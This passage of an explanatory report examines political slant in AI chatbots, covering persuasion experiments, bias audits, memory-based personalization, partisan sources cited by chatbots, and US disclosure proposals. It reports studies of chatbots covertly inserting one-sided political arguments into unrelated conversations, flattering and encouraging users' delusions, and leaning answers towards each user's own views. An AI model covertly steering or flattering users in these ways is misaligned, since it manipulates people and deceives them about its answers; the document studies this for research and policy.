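Most users will never read such a warning, so they will have to notice a slant themselves. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied how much noticing helps. They gave 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They randomly assigned each participant a version instructed to be liberal, a version instructed to be conservative, or one with neither instruction. Participants didn't know that the chatbot might be biased.

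In one task, participants acted as mayor and divided leftover city funds among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot, and then submitted a final version. The table shows how people changed their budgets after talking to a chatbot whose political slant opposed their own, in percentage points of the total.

| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
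|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

In both cases, people moved about 8% of the budget from their own party's usual priorities to the other party's. In the other task, they gave their opinion on obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than an ordinary one. The slanted chatbots often moved people towards their side in this task also, including people from the other party.

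Assigning the chatbots at random gives a simple test for under-correction. If people corrected fully for a chatbot's slant, it would make no difference on average whether they got the liberal or the conservative one. It did make a difference, so they corrected too little or not at all. This is unsurprising, since they had no warning and many had never heard of the topics.

When Fisher and colleagues asked afterwards whether the chatbot had been biased, 54% of those who had used a slanted one said it probably or definitely had. As far as the researchers could tell, these people were influenced about as much as those who hadn't noticed.

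People often worry most about this result, but it is weak evidence that noticing a slant doesn't help. Only about 100 people noticed, and they were split across two parties and two chatbots. Some may have recognized the bias only when the researchers asked about it, which was too late to correct for it. The chatbots' answers also varied between conversations, and the people who got the most one-sided answers were probably the most likely to notice. Those people also had the most slant to resist, so noticing could have helped them a good deal even if they ended up no less swayed than people who got milder answers.

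The evidence that knowing about AI protects people from its bias is also weak. Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people were clearly less influenced in only one comparison, of Democrats' opinions on subjects that conservatives usually support. Fisher and colleagues treat the protective effect as a hypothesis to test.

Perceiving a slant also made little difference in He and colleagues' fact-checking experiments. Only the first experiment showed a pattern that looked like correction, and only for true headlines that favoured the other party. The pattern had little chance to appear in the second experiment because participants chose their own chatbot and seldom picked one they saw as politically distant.

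In He and colleagues' experiments, participants' trust in a headline also changed when the chatbot called it unverifiable. For false headlines, trust fell by 0.49 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.66 in the second. For true headlines, it fell by 0.63 points in the first experiment but rose by 0.19 in the second. A reader who knows that a chatbot searches mainly one side's news outlets should be cautious when it calls a headline unverifiable, because those outlets may not have covered the story. Interpreting a commentator's silence poses the same problem, and the participants don't seem to have had a consistent way of solving it.

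We can't say how much participants should have discounted each chatbot's labels, because we don't know how much more often it labelled false headlines true when they favoured its own side. The right-leaning chatbot labelled 80% to 86% of true headlines correctly, and the left-leaning one 88% to 91%, but a chatbot can be less accurate without being more partisan. If neither chatbot's mistakes depended on which party a headline favoured, participants were right to give little weight to the chatbots' politics.

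### When the AI helps with the writing

Warnings have been least effective with AI writing assistants. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant set up to argue that social media is good for society, or that it is bad. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

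In 2026 Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published a larger study that added warnings. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective*, 2,582 participants wrote about sensitive topics with a tool that offered slanted autocomplete suggestions. The topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

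People who saw the slanted suggestions moved towards the AI's position, and many didn't realize that the tool was biased or that it had influenced them. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and explained it to others afterwards, but neither measure meaningfully reduced the shift.

One possible reason a warning would halve the effect of a conversation but do nothing for autocomplete suggestions is that a chatbot's argument is obviously someone else's. A warned user can read it with the slant in mind and give it less weight. An autocomplete suggestion appears in the middle of the user's own sentence. Once users have accepted it, or written something similar, the argument feels like their own, and there is no separate claim to discount. The earlier research by Petty and colleagues suggests why an explanation afterwards would also fail. To correct for an influence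 on their judgment, people need some idea of how large it was, and those who think their opinion hasn't changed will see nothing to correct.

The warnings also differed. Orchinik and Rand's participants read that AI models could have motives and could manipulate them. Scientific American says the warning about the writing tool concerned misinformation, which might lead people to look for false statements, but an opinion about the death penalty can be slanted without containing any. No one has yet tested the same warning with both kinds of AI, so either explanation could be right.

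### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the subject and participants had to engage with it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a slant that appeared without warning during ordinary use. They built a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited 3,160 registered voters, nearly all from California and Florida. The participants first used the chatbot for four weeks.

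For the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued with 1,422 of them about universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone. Whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes, the chatbot was supposed to add a sentence or two against the user's existing view. The remaining participants used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, 632 of this second group were assigned a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about UBI.

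The eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point after the covert argument and 21 points after the open conversation. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect on that question could be zero.

The covert argument had little effect partly because people rarely saw it. Four in ten participants never saw the chatbot mention UBI, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested conversation topics midway to create more openings. Low exposure doesn't fully explain the result, though, because people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. The arguments were also brief, with a median of 54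 words about UBI in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Users of the covertly slanted chatbot rated it 0.12 points more biased on a five-point scale than users of the ordinary chatbot rated theirs. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it about as much.

The open conversation is better evidence on whether people correct for a slant they can see. Participants changed their minds even though they rated it as far more biased than the chat about autumn that others had, by 1.28 standard deviations, and as far more likely to be trying to persuade them. As in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view, so some of the movement may have been a reasonable response to opposing arguments. But 21 points is a large shift for people who could tell they were hearing only one side.

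It is misleading to ask whether people who notice a slant are less influenced by it. The open conversation contained more one-sided argument than the covert one, which made it both much easier to recognize as biased and much more persuasive. Across different chatbots, influence and suspicion can therefore rise together, even if suspicion gives people some protection in any one conversation.

These results should ease the fear that an AI company could change many people's politics by slipping its opinions into conversations about other things. The effect was limited because UBI rarely came up and passing remarks do little, not because users recognized the slant and corrected for it. Users could therefore lose this protection when they raise a political subject themselves, for example by asking about a housing bill.

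Velez and colleagues tested something closer to that before the eight weeks began. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed either to give a balanced view or to present social media more positively. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert arguments about UBI, and more than half of the shift remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the topics differ, but it suggests that a slant in answers to questions people ask is a bigger concern than political remarks in answers about something else.

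Such questions are a small but not negligible share of what people ask. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of one week in September 2026, in which about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Their own chatbot mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of its conversations with the people it was meant to persuade. A company could also slant answers on every political subject at once, which this experiment on a single policy didn't test. Velez and colleagues point out that outside audits would have more chances to detect a slant that broad.

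### Why the right correction is hard to find

Researchers can seldom tell from these experiments whether people corrected too much or too little, because that requires knowing both the truth and the size of the slant. DiGiuseppe and Robison could use the economists' consensus as a reasonable standard of truth, but their chatbot argued for that consensus, so there was little slant to correct. Velez and colleagues used a slanted chatbot, but there is no correct amount of support for UBI to judge the correction against.

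A neutral chatbot is an imperfect substitute. Fisher and colleagues compared their slanted chatbots with one that had no political instructions. On subjects that liberals usually favour, this chatbot moved people in both parties in the liberal direction, and the liberal chatbot moved them no further. Someone who used the neutral chatbot as the standard would conclude that the liberal one had no slant on these subjects, but it is just as possible that both were slanted.

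A better test would use questions whose answers researchers can check later, such as forecasts of vote shares or unemployment. The chatbot would have a slant of known size and would sometimes make claims that went against it. Some users would learn the direction of the slant, others would also learn its size, and the rest would learn neither. Cain's house-price experiment did part of this with human advisers, but none of the AI experiments described here shows what share of a slant people removed.

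The closest evidence comes from a task unrelated to politics. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to diagnose a made-up disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. An AI recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 samples. It was right about 50, but always wrong about the 10 that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

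Students who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of those ten samples. Students told that the AI was right 80% of the time misclassified 20%, and those told that it was wrong 20% of the time misclassified 13%. The last group did clearly better than the first only in the second half of the task, and the middle group wasn't clearly different from either. On samples where the AI was right, the warned students did about as well as everyone else.

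These students rejected more of the AI's bad advice without rejecting its good advice, even though the warning hadn't mentioned which samples the AI got wrong. They could check the advice by looking at the cells, so they didn't need to work out the AI's bias and adjust for it. The warning probably encouraged them to check. Someone who asks a chatbot whether rent control works has no such easy check, and a similar warning may leave them only a choice between believing the answer and resisting it.

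Warning people did not fully remove the AI's influence, even when they could see the cells themselves. In another of Vicente and Matute's experiments, participants who received a warning along with the AI's recommendations still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

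## Whether an AI's slant is stable enough to learn

Learning an AI assistant's slant is worthwhile only if the slant lasts long enough for the user to correct for it. In most of the experiments on warnings, the researchers fixed the chatbot's slant in advance, so what they told participants about it stayed true. An ordinary assistant's slant can change from one month to the next, and it may differ between two people using the assistant on the same day.

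A learned correction can still help after an AI's slant changes. Moderate changes in size matter much less than changes in direction. Subtracting anything up to twice the true slant reduces the error, so a user who has learned to take 3 points off a forecast makes it worse only if an update shrinks the slant below 1.5 points or switches it to the other party. A user who removes only half the slant, as people did in the experiments with house prices and art agencies, has more room for error, because subtracting 1.5 points helps until the slant falls below 0.75.

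### Where slant enters

An assistant can pick up a slant from the text it first learns from. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the think tank Brookings, points to Reddit, whose users lean left, and Wikipedia, which conservatives often accuse of bias. Developers also choose which text to include. This part of the slant doesn't change until the developer trains a new model, and developers usually announce new models.

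In post-training, the next stage, developers pay people to score a model's answers and then train it to produce more of the kind that scored well, so both the raters' politics and the instructions they follow can affect the result. Post-training can change an assistant a good deal while its name hardly changes. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 regularly picked an answer when Brookings gave it political quizzes. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly refused, and sometimes said it was choosing at random because the researchers insisted.

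The company then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually don't see. The company can rewrite these instructions for everyone at once, in minutes, without retraining the model.

If the assistant searches the web, its answer can also take on the slant of the pages it finds. That slant can change without the company doing anything, because anyone can publish a new page. But the links under an answer are an unreliable guide to its slant. Brookings tested Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's social network Truth Social. The chatbot cited only a few outlets, all conservative, yet its quiz answers placed it on the left.

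ChatGPT's memory personalizes its answers using a user's past conversations, including things the user never asked it to remember. Even with memory off, a chatbot can often access the user's name and approximate location.

Users will usually hear about a new model, but they are much less likely to hear about a round of post-training or an edited system prompt. They may see a list of web sources or a memory setting, but not how the sources or personalization changed the answer.

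### Four audits and one chatbot

Researchers try to measure the combined result of all this with audits, in which they ask a chatbot a fixed set of questions and rate its answers. Recent audits have produced conflicting results, partly because they used different tasks.

In June 2026, the Washington Post asked six models the political questions that Westwood, Hall and Grimmer had used in their study of perceived slant. The Post limited each answer to 30 words (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*), and a reporter recorded whether it gave a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one, or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives most of the breakdown.

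| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Only right-leaning arguments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room to give context than the 30-word limit allowed. That is reasonable, but the limit can't fully explain the results, since Gemini fitted both sides into nearly every answer. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the results, and Google said the same of Gemini's few one-sided answers.

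In autumn 2025, Brookings researchers gave seven chatbots two quizzes designed for people: the 62-question Political Compass Test and a shorter one from the Pew Research Center. Gemini refused to take part. Most of the other mainstream chatbots leaned left, much as they had in tests from 2024.

The two audits disagree about Arya, a model that the right-wing social network Gab built to hold conservative views. Brookings found it the most conservative of the seven, while half of its answers to the Post contained only left-leaning arguments. Gab may have changed Arya between the audits, or the results may differ because Brookings used the ordinary chat window, while the Post used the interface for software developers (an API) and supplied its own system prompt. If some of Arya's conservatism comes from Gab's system prompt, the Post's test would not have captured that part.

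In a study published in May 2026, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), the biased answers from the first three leaned left, and Grok's mostly leaned right.

The largest of the four audits took place before Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) argues that people seldom ask a chatbot for its opinion and more often ask it to write something. The researchers combined 107 political proposals, such as adopting the euro, with 77 writing tasks, such as an opinion piece or a speech. Each combination had a neutral version, a version that called the proposal a good idea and a version that called it a bad idea. Six models produced about 148,000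 texts. Another AI model rated how far each text favoured or opposed the proposal, from +2 to −2, and the researchers compared the average ratings for the neutral versions with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties.

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's main centre-left party, but the differences between parties were too small to rule out chance. Grok differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender. On whether teachers and health workers should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok averaged +1.2, while the other five averaged almost exactly 0.

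Grok appears in all these audits and in the later round of the perceived-slant study, so its results show how much a model's measured slant depends on the test.

| Test | What Grok had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hall and co-authors, late summer 2025 | Answer policy questions, with Americans rating the slant | The most left-leaning of the major models |
| Brookings, autumn 2025 | Take the Political Compass Test | Further right than in earlier tests |
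| Brookings, autumn 2025 | Take the Pew quiz | On the left, as an "establishment liberal" |
| Forum AI, published May 2026 | Answer questions about the news | Biased answers leaned mostly right |
| Schaul, June 2026 | Answer policy questions in 30 words | Left-only answers slightly more common than right-only |
| Bruinsma and colleagues, July and August 2026 | Write political texts in Swedish | To the right of the other models on migration, crime and gender |

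Some of these results are compatible. Grok can be to the right of other chatbots and still give more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones, as it did in the Post's test. But a user who wants to correct for Grok's slant needs to know which way to adjust, and in these six results the direction depends on the subject and the task.

### Neutral compared with what?

Sweden and the United States have different political centres. Bruinsma and colleagues note that a similar method used in the United States placed all the models closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. The models may have behaved similarly in both countries. For example, the Post counted OpenAI's endorsement of single-payer health care as left-leaning, but in Sweden, where taxes already pay for most health care, the same view would hardly mark anyone as left-wing.

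A user therefore needs a measurement against the right reference point. A Swede who reads that chatbots lean left on American tests might correct for a slant that is very small by Swedish standards.

The Swedish result is also weaker evidence of moderation than it looks. In Chalmers University of Technology's press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the models often end up near the middle of Swedish politics, but the scoring method partly explains this. The researchers coded every party's position on every proposal as −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a model that scored 0 on everything would be between 1 and 2 points away from all eight parties, and closest to the party with the mildest positions. All the distances in the study fall within that range, between 1.45 and 1.92.

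A score near 0 can also result from one-sided texts that cancel out. The "neutral" version of a task could be to write an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites the writer to argue in favour. No model opposed any of the 107 proposals in most of its neutral-version texts. Apart from Grok, the models on average favoured both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83), a progressive proposal, and repealing the country's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), a conservative one. These models seem to have supported whatever the task proposed. If so, their slant comes largely from the user's request, and users can learn little about the text in front of them from an average over 107 proposals.

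When the task called a proposal a bad idea, the models argued against it at least 97% of the time. Someone who asks for an argument against the euro knows why the result is one-sided. The risk is greater when the wording of a request slants the answer without the user noticing.

The task can affect an AI's slant as much as the country can. OpenAI's model gave the most one-sided answers in the Post's test in June. A few weeks later, in the Swedish study, a different OpenAI model was the most balanced of the six, with mostly neutral or ambivalent texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. The tests also differed in language, length and scoring, and nobody has worked out which difference was responsible. Someone who had read only one of the results would have wrongly expected a similar degree of slant in the other test.

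These results carry the usual measurement uncertainty. Bruinsma and colleagues had not finished checking their AI rater against human raters. The Post's scoring relied on a reporter to decide which arguments were left-leaning, although an AI model given the same job agreed with the reporter 98% of the time.

### The audited model and the app

The Post and the Swedish researchers both used developer interfaces, which make it practical to send thousands of questions. Most people use an app or a website, where the company adds its own instructions, filters and tools. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested whether chatbots behave the same way in both settings.

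The study used 56 conversations, each with 20 exchanges, in which an AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. The conversations were split evenly between GPT-4o and GPT-5 and, for each model, between ChatGPT's website and the developer interface. Those on the developer interface used versions that OpenAI provides so that developers can test how the website's models behave. Research assistants rated each reply for bad behaviour, such as flattery and encouraging the delusion, and for good behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

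GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the developer interface as on the website. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the website version behaved worse. An auditor therefore can't use a standard adjustment to convert developer-interface results into website results.

The study had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and none were meant to test political slant. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports a similar problem with benchmark scores, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to delusions. Both studies show that auditors would have to test the apps to find out whether political audits are right about them, but neither shows that the audits are wrong.

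### Answers that lean towards the user

Personalization is the hardest source of slant to study through a developer interface, because the interface has no memory of the user's past conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes an audit that used people's own accounts instead.

In the last days before the 2026 US midterm elections, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants answered questions about their party, ideology and voting plans, which the researchers did not share with ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their accounts and recorded the replies. Some questions were about the Senate candidates' positions, the effects of tariffs or local election news.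 Others asked for voting advice, for example as a voter who cared most about the cost of living.

ChatGPT seldom gives exactly the same answer twice, so comparing one answer with memory on to one with memory off would prove little. The researchers therefore asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which setting had produced it.

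Personalized answers differed in slant from unpersonalized ones more than unpersonalized answers differed from each other. The extra difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party (Democratic or Republican).

The effect is small. If it is equally strong for both parties, a Democrat and a Republican who ask the same question will get answers about 0.2 standard deviations apart, or less than 0.2 points on the seven-point scale. That difference is very unlikely to decide anyone's vote. The researchers call their analysis preliminary and say the numbers may change. The result is also an average, so the effect could be larger for people who discuss politics with ChatGPT every day, but the published summary doesn't report them separately.

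Even a small slant towards each user's own side is hard to correct for, because users can't learn about it from the chatbot's public reputation. A pundit who leans left does so for the whole audience, but a chatbot's shifts towards Democrats and Republicans mostly cancel out when an auditor averages over both groups. The chatbot could therefore look balanced overall while leaning slightly towards nearly everyone who uses it.

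Users can't easily see the slant either. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers found no substantial difference in tone or in the sources it cited, and think the slant came from what the answers emphasized. A suspicious user could turn memory off and ask again, but answers also vary when the setting stays the same, and a gap of 0.1 points would be too small to notice amid that variation. Users also have little reason to be suspicious, since the answer leans towards what they already think. The students in the used-car experiment corrected least for a source on their own side.

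Personalization also affects how users should apply public information about a chatbot. If audits run without memory show that it leans slightly left, a Republican who corrects by that amount will tend to overcorrect slightly, because memory has already moved the answers to the right, while a Democrat who does the same will tend to correct too little. With effects as small as those found at Princeton, the error would be minor, but it would grow if companies made their chatbots adapt more closely to each user.

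### Partisan sites posing as local news

Web search can introduce a slant unrelated to the model's own leanings. In September 2026, analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, published an audit in Politico. They asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that 12 partisan websites had recently covered. The sites, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, all presented themselves as independent local news.

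Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the main results. The chatbots cited at least one of these sites in 48.2% of 168 answers, and only one answer mentioned that a site was partisan. ChatGPT cited them most often, in 17 of its 24 answers (70.8%), and Grok least often, in 7 of 24 (29.2%).

NewsGuard chose topics that the sites had covered, which made citations more likely, so the 48.2% does not measure how often election answers in general rely on such sites. In most cases the chatbots cited other sources too, and in 7.7% of answers a partisan site was the only source cited in the text. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini (Novaknown, *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites*, 2026).

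NPR found much the same thing in its own test. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes asking ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan congressional district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, said he had the most detailed published plan, and cited a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann. ChatGPT cited the network behind such sites in 19 responses, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Google's products avoided promoting the sites.

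A site that exists to promote McCann would praise his plan whether or not it was the best, so readers who knew what the Beacon was could ignore its praise. But a user who sees only ChatGPT's verdict and the site's local-sounding name has no reason to ignore that praise. Even NPR couldn't find out who ran the site.

This kind of slant can appear quickly. The Alaska Independent, a partisan site covering the state's Senate race, registered its web address on May 30, 2026, about five months before the election. Someone who had learned before then how a chatbot covered Alaskan politics would not have known about the site. The direction of the slant can also change. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones. NewsGuard thinks this may have more to do with how often the left-leaning sites published than with any bias in the chatbots. If so, right-leaning networks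 could reverse the slant by publishing more, without any change to the chatbots.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that chatbots failed less often than search engines in a test NPR ran with NewsGuard. AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search results did. But people using a search engine can choose which pages to open, while a chatbot has already combined its sources into one answer.

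### Changes within days

On September 29, 2026, the US government launched a chatbot on its website America.gov. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that on its first day the chatbot contradicted President Trump's claims about the 2020 election. When asked about widespread voter fraud, it said that official assessments had found none large enough to change the outcome. The next day it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections."

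It isn't clear whether officials changed the chatbot to protect the president. The White House said only that it would continue to update the site. The change was selective, since on the second day the chatbot still rejected Trump's claim that the country had suffered its worst inflation ever under Joe Biden. A user who tested it only on inflation would have wrongly concluded that nothing had changed.

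The cause is better documented for Grok. In July 2025, when an X user asked it for the biggest threat to Western civilization, it named misinformation and disinformation. Elon Musk called this an "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version named low birth rates instead. Brookings also cites a New York Times comparison of Grok's May and July 2025 versions, which found that its answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy.

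Brookings thinks the most likely cause of Grok's move to the right was fine-tuning, a form of post-training, though a company can also change an answer overnight by editing the system prompt. Either way, users who had learned Grok's slant in May would have needed to learn it again in July. They couldn't just reverse their old correction, because the Pew quiz still placed Grok on the left that autumn.

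People noticed these two changes because Musk announced one and journalists were watching the other, but changes without that attention are easier to miss. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 in October 2025 and compared the results with an August test that used the same opening prompts and developer interface. In August the model had shown about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name was the same. The change was an improvement for users, but it meant the August results were no guide to how the model behaved in October.

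These cases show that a chatbot can change quickly, but they don't show how often that happens. People noticed them because they were dramatic, and nobody has tracked the political slant of the main chatbots week by week in a way that would show whether such changes are typical.

### Pundits change too

Human commentators also change their minds, follow their audiences or move to a network with different politics. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, which they can't do with a pundit. The Swedish team collected its 148,000 texts in two weeks, more than any columnist could write in a lifetime. In principle, this should make a model's slant easier to measure than a person's.

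The repeated tests show some stability. The Post asked each model every question five times, and the proportions of left-leaning and right-leaning arguments hardly changed. In the Swedish study, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar patterns of support across the 107 proposals. Most mainstream chatbots that Brookings tested in 2025 leaned left, as they had in 2024, and the Post still found left-leaning arguments more common in 2026. An American who assumed throughout this period that the best-known chatbots leaned somewhat left would usually have been right about the direction.

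That is roughly what a pundit's audience knows, and it is enough for a modest correction to help on average, but not for a precise one. In the Post's test, left-only answers ranged from 7% for Gemini to 80% for OpenAI's model, so a correction that suited one would be far too large or too small for the other. Even the direction of Grok's slant is uncertain.

Asking a question thousands of times also measures only the version of a model that researchers can access. Bruinsma and colleagues warn that a model may behave differently in future under the same name, and they tested the models without any user's history. Their results also reached voters late. They collected the texts in July and August and presented the study at a conference in Boston in early September, but the paper is dated September 29, sixteen days after the election. Unlike a pundit's viewers, who can hear a change of side in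 the broadcasts, chatbot users have to wait for someone to test the model again.

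## Proposals for bias disclosures and ideological labels

Users who can't reliably learn a chatbot's slant from experience could still correct for it if someone told them what it was. Since 2025, officials, think tanks and companies have suggested several ways to disclose it. The proposals differ in what a company would have to disclose, who would measure the slant, who would see the result, and what would happen to a company that refused. Few of them would tell someone who asks about a housing bill the direction and size of the slant, which are the two facts they most need.

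### Disclosure to the government as a buyer

In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that restricts which language models federal agencies can buy. ("Woke" is a critics' word for left-wing views on race, sex and gender.) The order requires a model to seek the truth, which includes acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. The model must also be ideologically neutral, which means that developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

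Under the exception for judgments that users can see, a vendor can disclose a model's judgments instead of making the model neutral. It can do this by revealing the model's system prompt, specifications or test results. The order discourages officials from demanding a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which a competitor could copy. A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

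Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued detailed guidance in December 2025, which was the occasion for Andrew Hall's essay on letting users choose a perspective. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells every agency that buys a language model to ask the vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses;
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of how the developer trained and tested the product;
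- tutorials or guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles.

A vendor could supply all four without revealing anything about political slant. Cards often include test scores, but Vought doesn't require any that measure bias. An agency that wants more can ask for the system prompt, the methods and results of the developer's bias tests, the kinds of answer that filters block, and any changes the developer made to satisfy another government's rules. Much of this would interest ordinary users too, but each agency decides whether to ask for it, and the vendor sends it to the agency, not the public. Vought suggests that agencies may want the extra documents for models that the public will use.

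Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to write the rules into their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) passed them on to its buyers in May. The guidance will expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, objects that companies will lose contracts if their models don't match an agency's definition of neutrality. It expects the order to promote censorship and worsen people's access to information online. The order covers only federal purchases, but it could still affect the public, because a company that adjusts a model to win a government contract may find it easier to sell the same model to everyone.

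### Hidden aims as deception

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposed in July, would affect the chatbots that ordinary people use. US law has long prohibited companies from misleading reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC argues that AI companies market their assistants as giving the best answers they can, so a company that secretly steers the answers towards an ideological goal is deceiving its customers. In the agency's main example, a company trains a model to correct what its developers consider "historical injustices" in the facts. Under the proposal, errors caused by the technology's limits would not count as deception.

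A company could avoid liability by telling users what it was doing. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz (2026), the FTC requires such a disclosure to be prominent and clear enough to change what users would otherwise assume. A disclosure buried in the terms of service isn't enough, and a single notice that later disappears into fine print probably isn't either. The further the assistant departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be.

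This would fix one weakness of existing disclosures, that hardly anyone reads them. But the proposal covers a company's aims, and users need to know how the answers are slanted. Suppose two assistants favour left-leaning arguments about housing by the same amount, one because its developer instructed it to and the other because its training text leaned left. Users need to make the same correction for both, but only the first developer would clearly have anything to disclose. Even that disclosure might not help much, because a notice that an assistant "prioritizes fairness" could accompany a large slant or a trivial one.

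PPC Land points out that the proposal also does not specify where ordinary safety training ends and ideological steering begins. Nearly every developer trains its models to refuse some requests and to handle others carefully.

The comment period closed on July 31, and the FTC does not seem to have issued a final version as of early December 2026. A final statement would announce how the FTC intends to apply existing law but would not create a new legal duty. The agency would still have to persuade a court in an actual case.

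### Publishing the plan and the test results

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, wants developers to disclose much more, and to do so publicly. In *AI Transparency*, Burtell and Mahmood (2026) call on Congress to make the largest developers publish a "system specification" for their models. It would describe the training aims, the values the developer intends, the rules for different kinds of content, known limitations and the changes made in post-training. Developers would also have to publish the methods and results of their tests for truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In the meantime, the government could encourage the same disclosures through its purchasing.

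Burtell and Mahmood want the government to make companies disclose where they "set the ideological dial", not to decide it for them. They expect consumers to compare models and stop using those they dislike. Few people will read a technical document before asking about a housing bill, but journalists and advocacy groups could read it for them. Similarly, Burtell and Mahmood expect child safety groups to turn safety test results into something like film ratings for parents.

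OpenAI and Anthropic already publish long documents about how their models should behave, but Burtell and Mahmood complain that even these lack the detail needed to check a model's behaviour against its developer's intentions. More detail would help, but a specification still describes only what the developer intends. If a developer writes that its assistant should give both sides equal room, but the assistant favours one, users who read the specification will correct for that bias less than they otherwise would. The test results are therefore the more valuable half of the proposal.

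Burtell and Mahmood's evidence that executives deliberately bias their models is thin. They cite a social media exchange from April 2025 in which the investor Paul Graham suggested that OpenAI should steer ChatGPT towards better policies. Sam Altman thanked him for the "feature request" and said the company would do it. His reply reads more like a joke than an admission.

### Labels on sources

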